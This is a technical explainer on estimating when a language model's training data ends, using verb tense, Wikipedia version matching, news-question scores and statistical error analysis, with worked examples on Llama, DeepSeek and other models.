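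Suppose a downloaded model's stated cutoff is 2023, but the tense test with an empty system prompt gives 2025. The developer may have backdated the stated year, or the model may have learned it from text about older models. In either case, 2025 is the better estimate of when pretraining ended, and the investigator can check it by asking the model about events of 2024 and 2025. If the stated year is later than the test's estimate, newer post-training is a likely reason, but the tense test also tends to give early dates, which could explain a gap of a year or two.

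Two matching dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because someone with the weights could edit both, though the team didn't try the two edits together. An edit to verb tense would probably not change a model's preference for particular versions of Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia test might therefore expose the edit if it pointed to a version later than the edited year, but nobody has tested this either.

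## How mixed training data shifts the estimate

Two tests of the same model can give dates more than five years apart. OLMo 2 7B best matches Wikipedia as it stood in September 2018, but its verb tenses point to 2024, and its training data ended in December 2023. The model learned from text written in many different years, and each test is sensitive to a different part of that text. Old pages, repeated copies and thin coverage of recent months make a model look older than its newest text. Late training stages and text written by newer models can make it look newer than most of what it learned from.

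### Old pages in new crawls

A Common Crawl dump records web pages as they stand when the crawler visits, and many of them are years old by then. *DatedGPT* (2026) sorted web text by crawl year to build training sets for 2013 to 2024, and it points out that a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s. The crawl date therefore gives only a latest possible date for the text.

Old versions of Wikipedia articles get into new dumps in the same way, because other websites copy articles and often don't update the copies. Cheng and colleagues measured how many of these copies ended up in training sets by searching for the ten documents most similar to the first 512 words of each article. They kept a document if changing less than 20% of its characters would turn it into one of the article's monthly versions, and assigned it to the month whose version it matched most closely. In RedPajama's training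 set, over 80% of the copies matched versions from before 2023, although the developers had included a complete Wikipedia dump from March 2023. The limit of ten documents per article probably led to an undercount of copies of the most copied articles.

Newer dumps move the date forward only slowly, because each one also adds old pages. LLaMA's developers used five dumps from 2017 to 2020, RedPajama's used five from 2019 to 2023, and OLMo's used 20 that ran to mid-2023. OLMo's effective cutoff was the latest of the three, but still only early 2020. All three training sets also include C4, a cleaned version of the April 2019 dump, which Cheng and colleagues think pulled the models' effective cutoffs toward that date.

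### Copies that deduplication misses

Developers remove repeated text before training, but their programs can miss copies that differ slightly. Falcon-RW's training set contains two copies of a passage from the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty that differ only in their reference numbers. A citation numbered 147 in one copy is 148 in the other, probably because an editor added a source earlier in the article.

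C4's developers meant to keep only one copy of any three-sentence passage, but Cheng and colleagues still found two copies of the article on Natalie Portman, with the same sentences but different line breaks. In RedPajama's web data, they found ten word-for-word copies of the article on Adam Sandler, even though the developers had removed repeated paragraphs.

Most of the extra copies are old, because other websites had years to copy a 2019 version of an article, and every later crawl could collect those copies again. The March 2023 dump contains each article once.

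### Why the older copies win

As a simplification, suppose a language model gives each wording of a sentence a probability equal to its share of the training copies. If more than half of the copies date from after an edit, the new wording is more likely than the old one, so the edited version has lower perplexity. If fewer than half do, it has higher perplexity. The best-matching version in the Wikipedia test is therefore the one from the median copy date.

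For example, if five copies of an article date from 2017, 2018, 2019, 2022 and 2023, the best match is the 2019 version, and it would still be if the newest copy dated from 2026. Real models don't follow the shares exactly, but this explains how a model trained on a complete 2023 Wikipedia dump can match the Wikipedia of 2019.

It also explains why Pythia's sharp March 2020 minimum disappeared in the version trained on deduplicated data. The Pile contains three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia dump but only a small sample of Common Crawl, 22 of 3,679 chunks. Suppose each article also had two older copies from the web. The repeated dump would supply three of the five copies, so the median copy would date from March 2020. Without the repeats, the dump would supply one of three copies, and the median copy would be an older one. The newest text in both versions was the same age, so a difference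 between two models' Wikipedia dates doesn't show that one developer collected data later than the other.

### Thin coverage of the last months

People keep writing about an event long after it happens, in follow-up stories, court reports, encyclopedia articles and books. A training set that ends in December contains about six months of writing about a July event, but at most a few weeks of writing about a December one. How quickly mentions build up for a typical event is unclear, but a made-up example shows how this delay can shift the estimated date.

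Suppose every event gets 200 pages of coverage in the month it happens and 20 more in each later month. By the end of December, a July event has 300 pages, an October event has 240 and a December event has 200. A model that needs 300 pages to recall an event will know about events up to July, and one that needs 240 will know about events up to October. Their training data would appear to end in those months, even though both models learned from the same text, which runs through December.

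The number of mentions a real model needs to learn a fact depends on the model. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment that added invented facts to the pretraining text of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures to a fact and leveled off at around 1,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the chance of correct recall in OLMo rises roughly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, so going from 10 mentions to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

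In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labeled every person, place and thing in English Wikipedia, including those mentioned only by a pronoun, and trained models of up to one billion parameters on that text. The best predictor of a correct answer was the number of passages that mention both the subject of the question and its answer. OLMo 2 1B, which they tested for comparison, correctly answered 74% of questions whose subject and answer often appear together, but only 13.9% of all questions. Among their own models, larger ones recalled more of the facts found in at least 100 passages but did little better on rarer facts.

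Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested much larger models. They asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics, checked the references against databases, and scored their accuracy from 0 to 1. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The constants α, β and γ come from the data. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. In the middle of the range, ten times as many works on a topic raised the score by about 0.08, while ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.22 to 0.24 in three of the four model families.

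These results concern academic references, and the number of works on a topic only roughly indicates how often a single fact appears. Still, the results suggest that a larger model can recall events closer to the end of its training data. This fits the news scores of Gemma 3, which dropped four months earlier for the smaller version than for the larger one.

The variety of the training text matters as well as the quantity. *Facts in Stats* (2025) cites experiments in which models recalled a fact reliably only if their training data stated it in different wordings. Repeating one wording was not enough. A model may therefore learn less from 300 websites that carry the same news agency story than from 300 separately written articles. Models probably also recall events from the last weeks before a cutoff less reliably, since the varied retellings come later. Thin coverage is also one possible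 cause of the February 2023 step in the news scores that Pęzik and colleagues collected.

### A smaller, later stage of pretraining

Late text can have more influence than its quantity suggests. The best evidence is that the smaller second stage of OLMo 2's pretraining moved the tense-based year forward by two years in both models.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested checkpoints saved throughout training. The tense-based year stayed between 2020 and 2022 during the first stage and between 2023 and 2024 during the second. It did not drift upward as training went on, so the change in training text likely caused the jump.

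The training text changed in the same direction. The team counted verb tenses in sentences that mentioned a year, which gave 2017 for the first stage and 2023 for the second. But the year that most often followed the word "In" only moved from 2008 to 2010. The second stage still contained a lot of writing about earlier years, but more of it came from 2023 and treated the preceding years as past, which made the tense-based year later.

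Someone with only the finished OLMo 2 1B would get 2023 from the tense test and would see no sign that the same test gave 2021 after the larger first stage of training. The Wikipedia test would give October 2018, but older copies of Wikipedia articles can produce a date like that even in a model trained in a single stage.

Text from the end of training may have an advantage simply because the model was trained on it last. When Gottesman and colleagues tested their one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps, it had learned the largest share of new facts in the final interval. *Facts in Stats* describes earlier work in which a model's knowledge of a fact built up through many small updates and faded unless the fact came up again. A fact from the final stage has had little time to fade. The same should apply when a developer continues pretraining an existing base model on recent text, as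 OpenAI probably did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Late facts from misdated documents

A model can also learn about later events from text that its developer believed was older. The clearest cases come from models trained only on historical text, because any knowledge of later events must be there by mistake. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They used a program to filter out documents with anachronistic wording, but talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. It also had some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

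Levine and colleagues give two ways this can happen. A catalog may list a modern document under the wrong date, or an old book may contain an introduction or footnotes that an editor added decades later. In the second case, later facts get in even if the book's original publication date is correct.

A broad test can miss such leaks almost completely. Luo and colleagues asked talkie about 1,025 events from after 1930. It scored 0.0% under their strict criterion, which requires the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, and 0.9% under a looser one that requires only the detail. From these results, an investigator would reasonably conclude that the training text ended in 1930, but talkie's answer to a single question about Roosevelt would show that some of the text was later.

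Luo and colleagues had the full training text of their 1913 model, but they could not explain all of its knowledge of later events. They traced its answer about the founding of Czechoslovakia to one volume, but the answer gave the right year and a different day from the volume's. The model also correctly gave 1919 as the founding year of the International Labour Organization, and they have not found the source of that date.

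An investigator testing a modern model usually can't search its training text. If the model knows one isolated fact from 2026, it was almost certainly trained on some text from 2026, but the developer may not have intended to include any.

### Post-training and generated text

Post-training examples are often newer than the pretraining text and are increasingly written by other models. *DatedGPT* notes that answers from human writers or modern models may contain knowledge from after the intended cutoff, and that such knowledge is hard to detect and remove. A model trained on these answers can learn about events that don't appear in any of the documents its developer collected.

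Levine and colleagues ran into this problem even though they avoided ready-made examples. They wrote the first examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to converse with it. They say this inevitably made its behavior more modern. After this training, an earlier version with seven billion parameters answered in listicles.

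Transcription can also introduce later facts into old documents. When Levine and colleagues tried transcribing scanned pages with modern image-reading models, the models sometimes inserted modern facts into the text. A model trained on a correctly dated document can therefore learn facts from decades after that date.

But if a model knows more about late events after post-training, the examples need not have supplied that knowledge. Post-training also makes a model better at answering questions, so it can bring out facts from pretraining. The results that Luo and colleagues report for historical models, under the looser criterion, show how large this effect might be:

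| Model | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, after post-training | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| 1913 model, base model | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| 1913 model, after post-training | 20.3% | 0.6% |

Talkie's score on later events tripled, but its score on earlier events rose sixfold. Talkie getting better at answering questions could explain both increases. For the 1913 model, Luo and colleagues built the post-training answers almost entirely from words in pre-1913 documents, so those answers are unlikely to have added later facts. The model's score on later events still rose slightly, from about five events to seven, but a change that small could be chance.

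### One mixture, several dates

A small invented training set shows how the tests can disagree. Suppose it has 500 pages from 2019 that name Alvarez as a city's mayor and 100 pages from 2023 that name Brandt, who won that year's election. This gives five old pages for every new one, similar to the mix of Wikipedia copies in RedPajama. Suppose also that the model's probabilities match these shares, so it gives "Alvarez" a probability of 0.83 and "Brandt" 0.17.

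The Wikipedia test compares the 2019 and 2023 versions of the city's page. If they differ in ten of 512 tokens, and the model favors the 2019 token by five to one each time, the 2023 version's perplexity is 5^(10/512) times that of the 2019 version, or about 3% higher, so the test returns 2019.

Asking the model who the mayor is also gives an estimate of 2019, because "Alvarez" is the more likely answer. If an investigator asks 20 times with random sampling on, "Brandt" should come up about three times. Asking who won the 2023 election avoids the influence of the old pages, since none of them mention it, and gives an estimate of 2023 if 100 pages are enough for this model to learn the result.

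The verb-tense test needs a few more assumptions. Suppose each page mentions its own year and every earlier year once, but later years only a tenth as often, because people write much more about the past than about the future. Suppose also that writers use the past tense in half of their mentions of the current year. The 600 pages then contain these verbs:

| Year mentioned | Past tense | Present or future tense |
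|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 600 | 0 |
| 2019 | 350 | 250 |
| 2020, 2021 and 2022 (each) | 100 | 50 |
| 2023 | 50 | 100 |

The present and future forms first outnumber the past forms in 2023, so the test returns 2023 even though five-sixths of the pages date from 2019. The old pages would change this result only if they outnumbered the new pages by more than ten to one, and the test would then return 2020. For the mayor's name, the old pages determine the answer as soon as they are in the majority. This difference may partly explain why, for the newer models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested, the tense test came closer than the Wikipedia test to the end of the training data.

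| Test | Date returned |
|---|---|
| Best-matching version of the page | 2019 |
| "Who is the mayor?", most likely answer | 2019 |
| The same question asked 20 times | mostly 2019, about three answers from 2023 |
| "Who won the 2023 election?" | 2023, if 100 pages are enough |
| Verb tense | 2023 |

The model's self-reported cutoff is missing from the table because the 600 pages don't determine it. Post-training or the system prompt usually does.

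The plain questions about Vietnamese provinces that Phan and Nguyen asked are probably a real example of old text winning in this way.

The disagreement in the table shows that the training text is mixed, but not how the developer used it. The developer could have trained a new model on all 600 pages in random order, or trained one on the 500 old pages in 2019 and added the 100 new ones four years later. The new pages would probably have more influence on the second model because it was trained on them last, but an investigator who doesn't know the proportions can't distinguish that from the effect of having more new pages.

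### Traces of training order

To tell these two histories apart, an investigator would need to know the order in which the model learned its facts. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found in *Fresh in Memory* that a model's internal activity contains information about this order. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a made-up one, so that nothing learned in pretraining could reveal the order. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on one group after another, with five passes through each.

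They then asked the model about each made-up name and recorded its internal activity. The average activity for each of the six groups lay roughly along a straight line, in the order the model had been trained on them. A probe, a simple classifier applied to this activity, could tell names in the first group from names in the last with about 90% accuracy, even for names not used to train the probe. Neighboring groups were harder to separate, especially the early ones.

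To test how well this trace survives, the team trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together. Accuracy at telling the first group from the last fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too low to place a single fact, but the six averages stayed in their original order, so the order could still be recovered from many facts together.

Later training can change the trace, so it does not record when the model first saw something. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues retrained the model on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the most recent position. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved it toward that position. When they looked for a trace of when the model had seen individual training questions, instead of individual people, they found only a weak one. A probe identified a question's training stage about 60% of the time,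 and mixed training erased this trace completely.

The team got similar results with Qwen2.5 models and with an eight-billion-parameter Llama, for which the probe reached about 85%. But in all of these experiments, the team chose the order of the groups of facts used for fine-tuning. Nobody has shown that the method can recover the order of unknown pretraining text.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that someone with the weights could fine-tune the model on groups of invented facts in a known order, find the direction in its activity that separates early from late, and check where facts from pretraining fall along it. In one encouraging result, the direction calculated from only the last two groups also put the four earlier ones in the right order.

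Pretraining would make this much harder, because some facts appear in far more text than others. The winner of the 2012 US election keeps appearing in text from every later year, so it could look recent, while an obscure event from the final stage could look old. Developers also usually shuffle the text within a stage. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed the six groups from the start, the probe did no better than chance. The method could therefore detect at most the boundaries between stages, and would detect none in a model trained in one shuffled run.

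### A top-up or a new training run

Suppose an anonymous model can describe many events from the spring of 2026, but best matches Wikipedia as it stood in 2022. The developer may have trained a model from 2022 further on recent text, or may have trained a new model on data that included old copies of Wikipedia. RedPajama, for example, was a new model in 2023 but matched the Wikipedia of 2019.

Correct answers about the spring of 2026 prove that some of a model's training used text from that time or later, or text from a newer model. They don't prove that the developer trained a new model that year or carried out a large new training run, because a small amount of training data may be enough to produce them. OLMo 2's smaller second stage moved its tense-based year by two years, and a few misdated documents may have been enough to teach talkie about the United Nations.

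The range of a model's latest knowledge can help show whether its training included a small, selective top-up or a large amount of recent text. If the model knows about new software but not about elections or sports from the same months, a small top-up is a good explanation. If it can also answer questions about minor events in many countries, its training probably included a large amount of recent text, because a model needs enough mentions of each event to learn about it. An investigator should therefore ask about unrelated subjects from the latest period, including events that got little coverage.

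A model with broad knowledge of recent events may still be built on an old base model. A developer can continue pretraining the old model on a very large amount of new text, and the result could answer all of these questions as well as a model trained from scratch.

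## How large the error is

A measured date can contain both random and systematic error. Random error comes from asking few questions near the boundary, where some lucky guesses or unlucky misses can move the date. Asking more questions about the same weeks reduces it. Systematic error comes from the test or the model. For example, if a model learned little about the last months of its training data, its scores will fall too early however many questions an investigator asks.

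Jia's stock-market test had errors of both kinds. Doubling the number of answers per month from 20 to 40 for three models moved no measured cutoff by more than a month, but making the sampling less random moved one cutoff by four months.

### How many questions a date needs

Suppose an investigator has to choose between two possible boundary dates a few weeks apart. Only questions about events between those dates can help. If the later date is right, the model's training text covers the events and it answers a share *p* of the questions correctly. If the earlier date is right, it can only guess, and it answers a smaller share *q* correctly. By Bayes' rule, a correct answer multiplies the odds in favor of the later date by *p*/*q*, and a wrong one multiplies them by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). The logarithms of these factors add up from question to question. When the later date is right, their average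 is

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This quantity, *D*, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two success rates, measured in nats. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and three nats by about 20, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 3/*D* questions.

With success rates of 0.80 and 0.05, *D* is 2.22 − 0.31 = 1.91 nats, so two questions are enough. With rates of 0.18 and 0.07, which come from Gemma 3 4B's news scores before and after its drop, *D* is 0.170 − 0.103 = 0.067 nats, and the investigator needs about 45 questions. The table treats half the average score as the success rate, which ignores the difference between one full answer and two partial ones.

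| Model | Rate before the last drop | Rate after | Nats per question | Questions for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented strong model | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.91 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.465 | 0.025 | 1.04 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.44 | 0.065 | 0.55 | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.36 | 0.095 | 0.26 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.067 | 45 |

LLMLagBench has about seven questions a week, so the last column is also roughly the number of days of news the test needs. That is half a week for Claude Sonnet 4 and six to seven weeks for Gemma 3 4B.

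These are best cases. The formula gives an average, and with 45 questions the small Gemma's answers would still favor the wrong date about one time in six. If the earlier date is the right one, each question provides only 0.051 nats of evidence, and the investigator needs about 59 questions. The investigator also has to estimate both success rates from the same answers and search several years instead of comparing two dates. For a model this weak, a margin of two or three months is more realistic than seven weeks.

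The calculation also assumes that the success rate drops all at once. On the leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain, some models come close to this. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.14 on events of June 2024 and 0.14 on events of July. Claude Opus 4.5 faded over several months:

| Month of events | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1.50 |
| January 2025 | 1.09 |
| February 2025 | 0.62 |
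| March 2025 | 0.21 |
| April 2025 | 0.46 |
| May 2025 | 0.14 |
| June 2025 | 0.00 |

PELT puts the last changepoint in January 2025, but the model still earned points on events from April. More questions would measure the decline in its scores more accurately but would not reduce it to a single date. For such a model, it is better to report when the decline starts and ends.

### Gaps between measured and reported dates

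Comparing measured dates with reported cutoffs shows roughly how large the systematic error is. Of the 35 models that Pęzik and colleagues tested, 23 have both a reported cutoff and at least one changepoint. The table gives the month of the last changepoint minus the reported month.

| Gap | Models |
|---|---|
| 7 months late | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| 2 months late | Grok-4 |
| 1 month late | Grok-3 |
| None | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
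| 1 month early | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, Jamba Large 1.7 |
| 3 months early | Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Command A |
| 5 months early | Llama 4 Scout |
| 6 months early | Kimi K2 |
| 7 months early | Gemma 3 4B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku |
| 9 months early | GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.1 8B |
| 11 months early | GPT-OSS-20B |
| 18 months early | Command R+ |

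The median estimate is three months early, and the estimates range from 18 months early to seven months late. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the only model whose estimate is more than two months late, probably because OpenAI added newer text after the cutoff it reported.

Some of the reported dates are doubtful. Pęzik and colleagues list July 2024 for the two GPT-OSS models, but the model card, OpenAI's *gpt oss*, gives June 2024, and the developer page, OpenAI's *gpt oss 120b*, gives 1 June. The table above uses June, which reduces the gap for GPT-OSS-120B from ten months to nine. For Jamba Large 1.7, Pęzik and colleagues found two cutoffs, March 2024 and 22 August 2024. The August date is seven weeks after the release date they list, so at least one of those dates is wrong. With the August cutoff, Jamba's gap would be six months instead of one.

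The cutoff for Kimi K2 comes from a third-party website. The entry for Command R+ seems to mix two versions of the model. Its reported cutoff is July 2024, but the model gave its cutoff as January 2023, the month its news scores fell sharply. Without these two models, the median is still three months early, and the range narrows to between 11 months early and seven months late.

The error also depends on which of the developer's dates you compare the estimate with. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 is one month earlier than its reliable knowledge cutoff but three months earlier than the end of its training data.

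The gap depends strongly on how well a model answers questions about the years it knows. The next table groups the remaining 21 models by their average score before the first changepoint.

| Average score (0–2) | Models | Median gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 or more | 9 | none | 3 months early to 7 late |
| 1.0 to 1.3 | 6 | 2 months early | 7 to 1 months early |
| Below 0.9 | 6 | 8 months early | 11 to 5 months early |

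Thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff would produce this pattern. An investigator can also use an anonymous model's average score to estimate roughly how much early bias to expect. But the groups are small and include several closely related models, and a high score doesn't guarantee a small gap. Claude Opus 4.5, which is on the leaderboard but not in the paper, averaged more than 1.5 in 2021 and 2022, yet its last changepoint comes seven months before its listed cutoff of August 2025.

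Most other tests also give early dates:

| Test | Models | Median gap | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| News questions | 21 | 3 months early | 11 months early to 7 late |
| Stock-market outcomes (Jia) | 7 | 4 months early | 8 months early to 1 late |
| Economic figures (FinDendro) | 3 | 3 quarters early | 10 quarters early to none |
| Verb tense, by month | 13 | 2 months early | 9 months early to 61 late |
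| Best-matching Wikipedia version | 13 | about 3 years early | 63 to 6 months early |

The rows cover different models, so they aren't a fair ranking of the tests. The last two rows also cover only base models, whose estimated dates van Adrichem and colleagues compared with the end of the training data.

### Six dates for the Llama 3 models

Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B all have a reported cutoff of December 2023. Four research teams have dated at least one of them, with these results:

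| Measured date | Test | Model | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Best-matching Wikipedia version | Llama 3.1 8B | 55 |
| Second quarter of 2021 | Economic figures | Llama 3.3 70B | about 30 |
| March 2023 | News questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| April 2023 | Verb tense, by month | Llama 3.1 8B | 8 |
| September 2023 | News questions | Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B | 3 |
| December 2023 | Stock-market outcomes | Llama 3.1 70B | 0 |

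Model size explains only a small part of the spread. The news test gave dates about six months apart for the two sizes. The Wikipedia and verb-tense dates, both for the 8B model, are almost four years apart. For Llama 3.3 70B, the dates from the economic figures and the news questions are more than two years apart.

Random error doesn't explain the spread either. In a version of FinDendro that asked for predictions as of a past date, Qian and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B gave the correct figure 51% of the time up to its boundary and 29% afterward. By the formula above, telling those rates apart takes about 29 questions, which is roughly how many each quarter provides. Random error might therefore move the boundary by a quarter or two, but it is unlikely to move it by ten.

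The dates differ mainly because they measure different things. May 2019 is the age of the Wikipedia text that the model predicts best, and old copies of articles probably account for it. April 2023 is the point at which the model stops expecting the past tense. September 2023 is where recall of news events gives out. (A footnote in the paper by Pęzik and colleagues puts it in October.)

The 2021 date marks the end of reliable recall of exact economic figures, which are much harder to recall than the name of a shooting victim. FinDendro's mix of questions changed in 2021, which may also have made the date too early.

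The exact match in December 2023 is limited evidence that the test is accurate. Jia's test counts every outcome a model gives, whether right or wrong, and Llama 3.1 70B was right about the direction of the market in 68% of the earlier months. The model also gives December 2023 as its cutoff. It may have learned that date in post-training and stopped giving outcomes there, in which case the test measured its tendency to withhold answers rather than the extent of its knowledge.

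Averaging the six dates would give mid-2022, a year and a half too early. Averaging helps when errors fall on both sides of the true date, but here none of the dates is too late. Without a reported cutoff, the investigator should give most weight to the latest date supported by correct answers about unpredictable events. For these models, that date is September 2023.

### Two tests that agree on DeepSeek

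For DeepSeek's models, tests on different material give nearly the same date. The news scores of three models fell in the same weeks of 2024:

| Month of events | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 0.86 | 1.21 | 1.43 |
| July 2024 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| August 2024 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| September 2024 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

FinDendro's boundary for DeepSeek-V3.2, the third quarter of 2024, includes July. V3.2 also gives July 2024 when asked for its cutoff.

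The FinDendro date is less precise than a quarter, however, because its two-quarter average can place a boundary one quarter too late. This may have happened here, since V3.2 still gave about a third of the figures correctly after its boundary, slightly more than the 27% guessing rate assumed in the threshold. The result therefore fits knowledge that ends anywhere from late June to September.

The agreement between the two tests makes a boundary around July 2024 more credible, because news stories and economic figures are very different material. The three news dates support each other less, because the models probably share much of their pretraining text. DeepSeek reports no cutoff to check against, so both tests could be early by the same few months.

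Gemini 2.5 Flash appears to be an example of such a shared error. Pęzik and colleagues and Jia used different questions and rules, and both put its training cutoff at June 2024, but Google reports January 2025. The model refused 99% of the news questions about events after its last changepoint, and it gives July 2024 as its own cutoff. It may avoid questions about anything later, which would affect both tests in the same way. Its training data may also contain little about the second half of 2024.

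### How precise a date can be

For a large model with high scores and a sharp drop, the news test can place the boundary to within a week or two. The end of the training data is much less certain. It is often within three months of the boundary, but the results for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash suggest allowing a margin of about seven months.

For a small model, the boundary may be off by two or three months. In the low-scoring group above, the reported cutoff came five to eleven months after the boundary. An interval about a year wide is reasonable for such a model. If the test finds no drop, as with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the investigator should report that the test could not date the model.

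Frequent refusals don't necessarily make the date less precise. Eight models with reported cutoffs refused at least half of the news questions, yet their estimated dates were a median of only two months too early. Refusals can even help by removing lucky guesses. Mistral Small 3.2 attempted only 15 questions about events of 2025 and got them all wrong, whereas PLLuM, which was built by training that model further, earned some points on events after its cutoff. If Gemma 3 4B refused more of the questions it couldn't answer, so that its success rate after the drop was 0.01 instead of 0.07, dating it would take nine questions instead of 45.

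A model may refuse questions it could answer, so the date at which its refusals start may be very sharp and still come well before the end of the training data. Unless a multiple-choice test without a refusal option confirms that date, it is only the earliest the training data could end.

### Reporting an interval

An honest estimate includes a date range and a description of the test. Suppose Llama 3.3 70B were anonymous. Its last changepoint is 3 September 2023, and its correct answers about events shortly before then set the lower end of the range. To set the upper end, the investigator needs to allow for the test's bias towards early dates, using results from other models.

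That allowance should not be too narrow. Apart from the Llama models, the high-scoring group has seven members, and none of them is more than one month early. An interval based on those seven would end in October 2023 and miss the reported cutoff of December. Using all 18 models outside the Llama 3 family works better. For 15 of them, the reported cutoff fell between two months before the measured boundary and seven months after it. Seven months after September 2023 is April 2024, so the investigator could write:

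> On English-language news questions, the model's knowledge falls off within about a week of 3 September 2023. Its training data probably ended between September 2023 and April 2024. It cannot have ended after 6 December 2024, when the developer released the model.

The week and the seven months have to be kept separate because they measure different kinds of error. Resampling the test questions, for example, measures only the random error. FinCutBench's range for GPT-6 Astra covers a single month, but it is still one month too late.

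The investigator should also report the number of questions per month, the rule or penalty that produced the date, the refusal rates before and after that date, the sampling settings and the day of the test. An investigator who compares the result with a developer's cutoff should name the page that gives the cutoff and say whether it refers to reliable knowledge or to the end of the training data.

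## Matching a date to a known model or an unreleased version

An investigator who has a measured date and a margin of error can compare them with the training cutoffs of candidate models. If a candidate's training data ended clearly before the measured date, the investigator can nearly always rule it out, because it could not have learned about the later events that the anonymous model knows. If the data ended several months after the measured date, the candidate is only somewhat less likely, because measured dates tend to be too early.

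### A worked example

Suppose news questions put an anonymous model's boundary in September 2025, and three candidates have reported cutoffs of April 2025, October 2025 and April 2026. To weigh them, the investigator needs to know how often the news test misses by a given amount. The 21 models that Pęzik and colleagues tested and that have a usable reported cutoff give a rough answer:

| Measured date compared with reported cutoff | Models |
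|---|---|
| 7 to 9 months late | 1 |
| 4 to 6 months late | 0 |
| 1 to 3 months late | 2 |
| 0 to 2 months early | 7 |
| 3 to 5 months early | 5 |
| 6 to 8 months early | 3 |
| 9 to 11 months early | 3 |
| 12 to 14 months early | 0 |

With so few models, an empty row doesn't mean such a gap is impossible, so the calculation adds half a model to every row. If the three candidates start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives each one a probability equal to its row's adjusted count divided by 11.5, the sum of the three adjusted counts.

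| Candidate | Reported cutoff | Gap if this is the model | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | April 2025 | 5 months late | 0.5 | 4% |
| B | October 2025 | 1 month early | 7.5 | 65% |
| C | April 2026 | 7 months early | 3.5 | 30% |

A's cutoff is closer to the measured date than C's, but C is seven times as likely to be the match. Ranking the candidates by distance alone would put A second, ahead of C.

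The 4% for A comes entirely from the added half model. If the anonymous model also correctly answers questions about unpredictable events in the summer of 2025, it could be A only if A's developer added newer text after the reported cutoff, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The list may be incomplete. Suppose the investigator adds a fourth possibility, a model nobody has announced, and gives all four an equal chance of 25%. If the unannounced model's cutoff is equally likely to fall in any of the eight rows, its average count is 3.1. B's probability then falls to 51% and C's to 24%. The unannounced model's probability is 21%, only slightly below its initial 25%, because a date does little to exclude a model whose cutoff is unknown.

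The percentages also depend on which past errors the investigator uses. If the anonymous model scores very well on older news, the nine strongest of the 21 models are a better comparison, and using only their errors lowers C's probability in the three-way example to 9%. Adding one more strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, whose measured date was seven months early, brings it back up to 23%.

Other evidence can easily outweigh the date. If the way the model splits text into tokens were nine times as likely for C as for A or B, C's probability in the first calculation would rise from 30% to about 80%.

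### The dates that developers declare

The candidates' cutoffs usually come from developers' documentation, which can list more than one date for a model. For example, using the end of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data instead of its reliable cutoff moves the date by six months, or two rows in the error table. Many models have no reported cutoff, including the DeepSeek and Mistral models that Pęzik and colleagues tested.

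When a candidate model is available, it is better to give it the same questions as the anonymous model and compare their scores month by month. Hard questions or thin coverage of recent events should affect two copies of the same model equally, so much of the systematic error cancels out. This comparison isn't possible with an unreleased candidate.

Two laws now require developers to publish some dates. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but it doesn't mention dates. The European Commission's template for that summary, from July 2025, does. It asks for:

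- the month and year in which the provider last acquired or collected training data
- the first and last month of collection for web data that the provider's own crawlers gathered
- the date on which the provider placed the model on the EU market.

If the provider built the model by modifying an earlier general-purpose model, the template also has a field for that model's name, which is more direct evidence of lineage than any date.

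California's AB 2013, enacted in 2024, covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers had to begin publishing documentation about their training data by 1 January 2026. The documentation must include the data collection period, whether collection is ongoing, and the dates they first used the datasets to develop the system.

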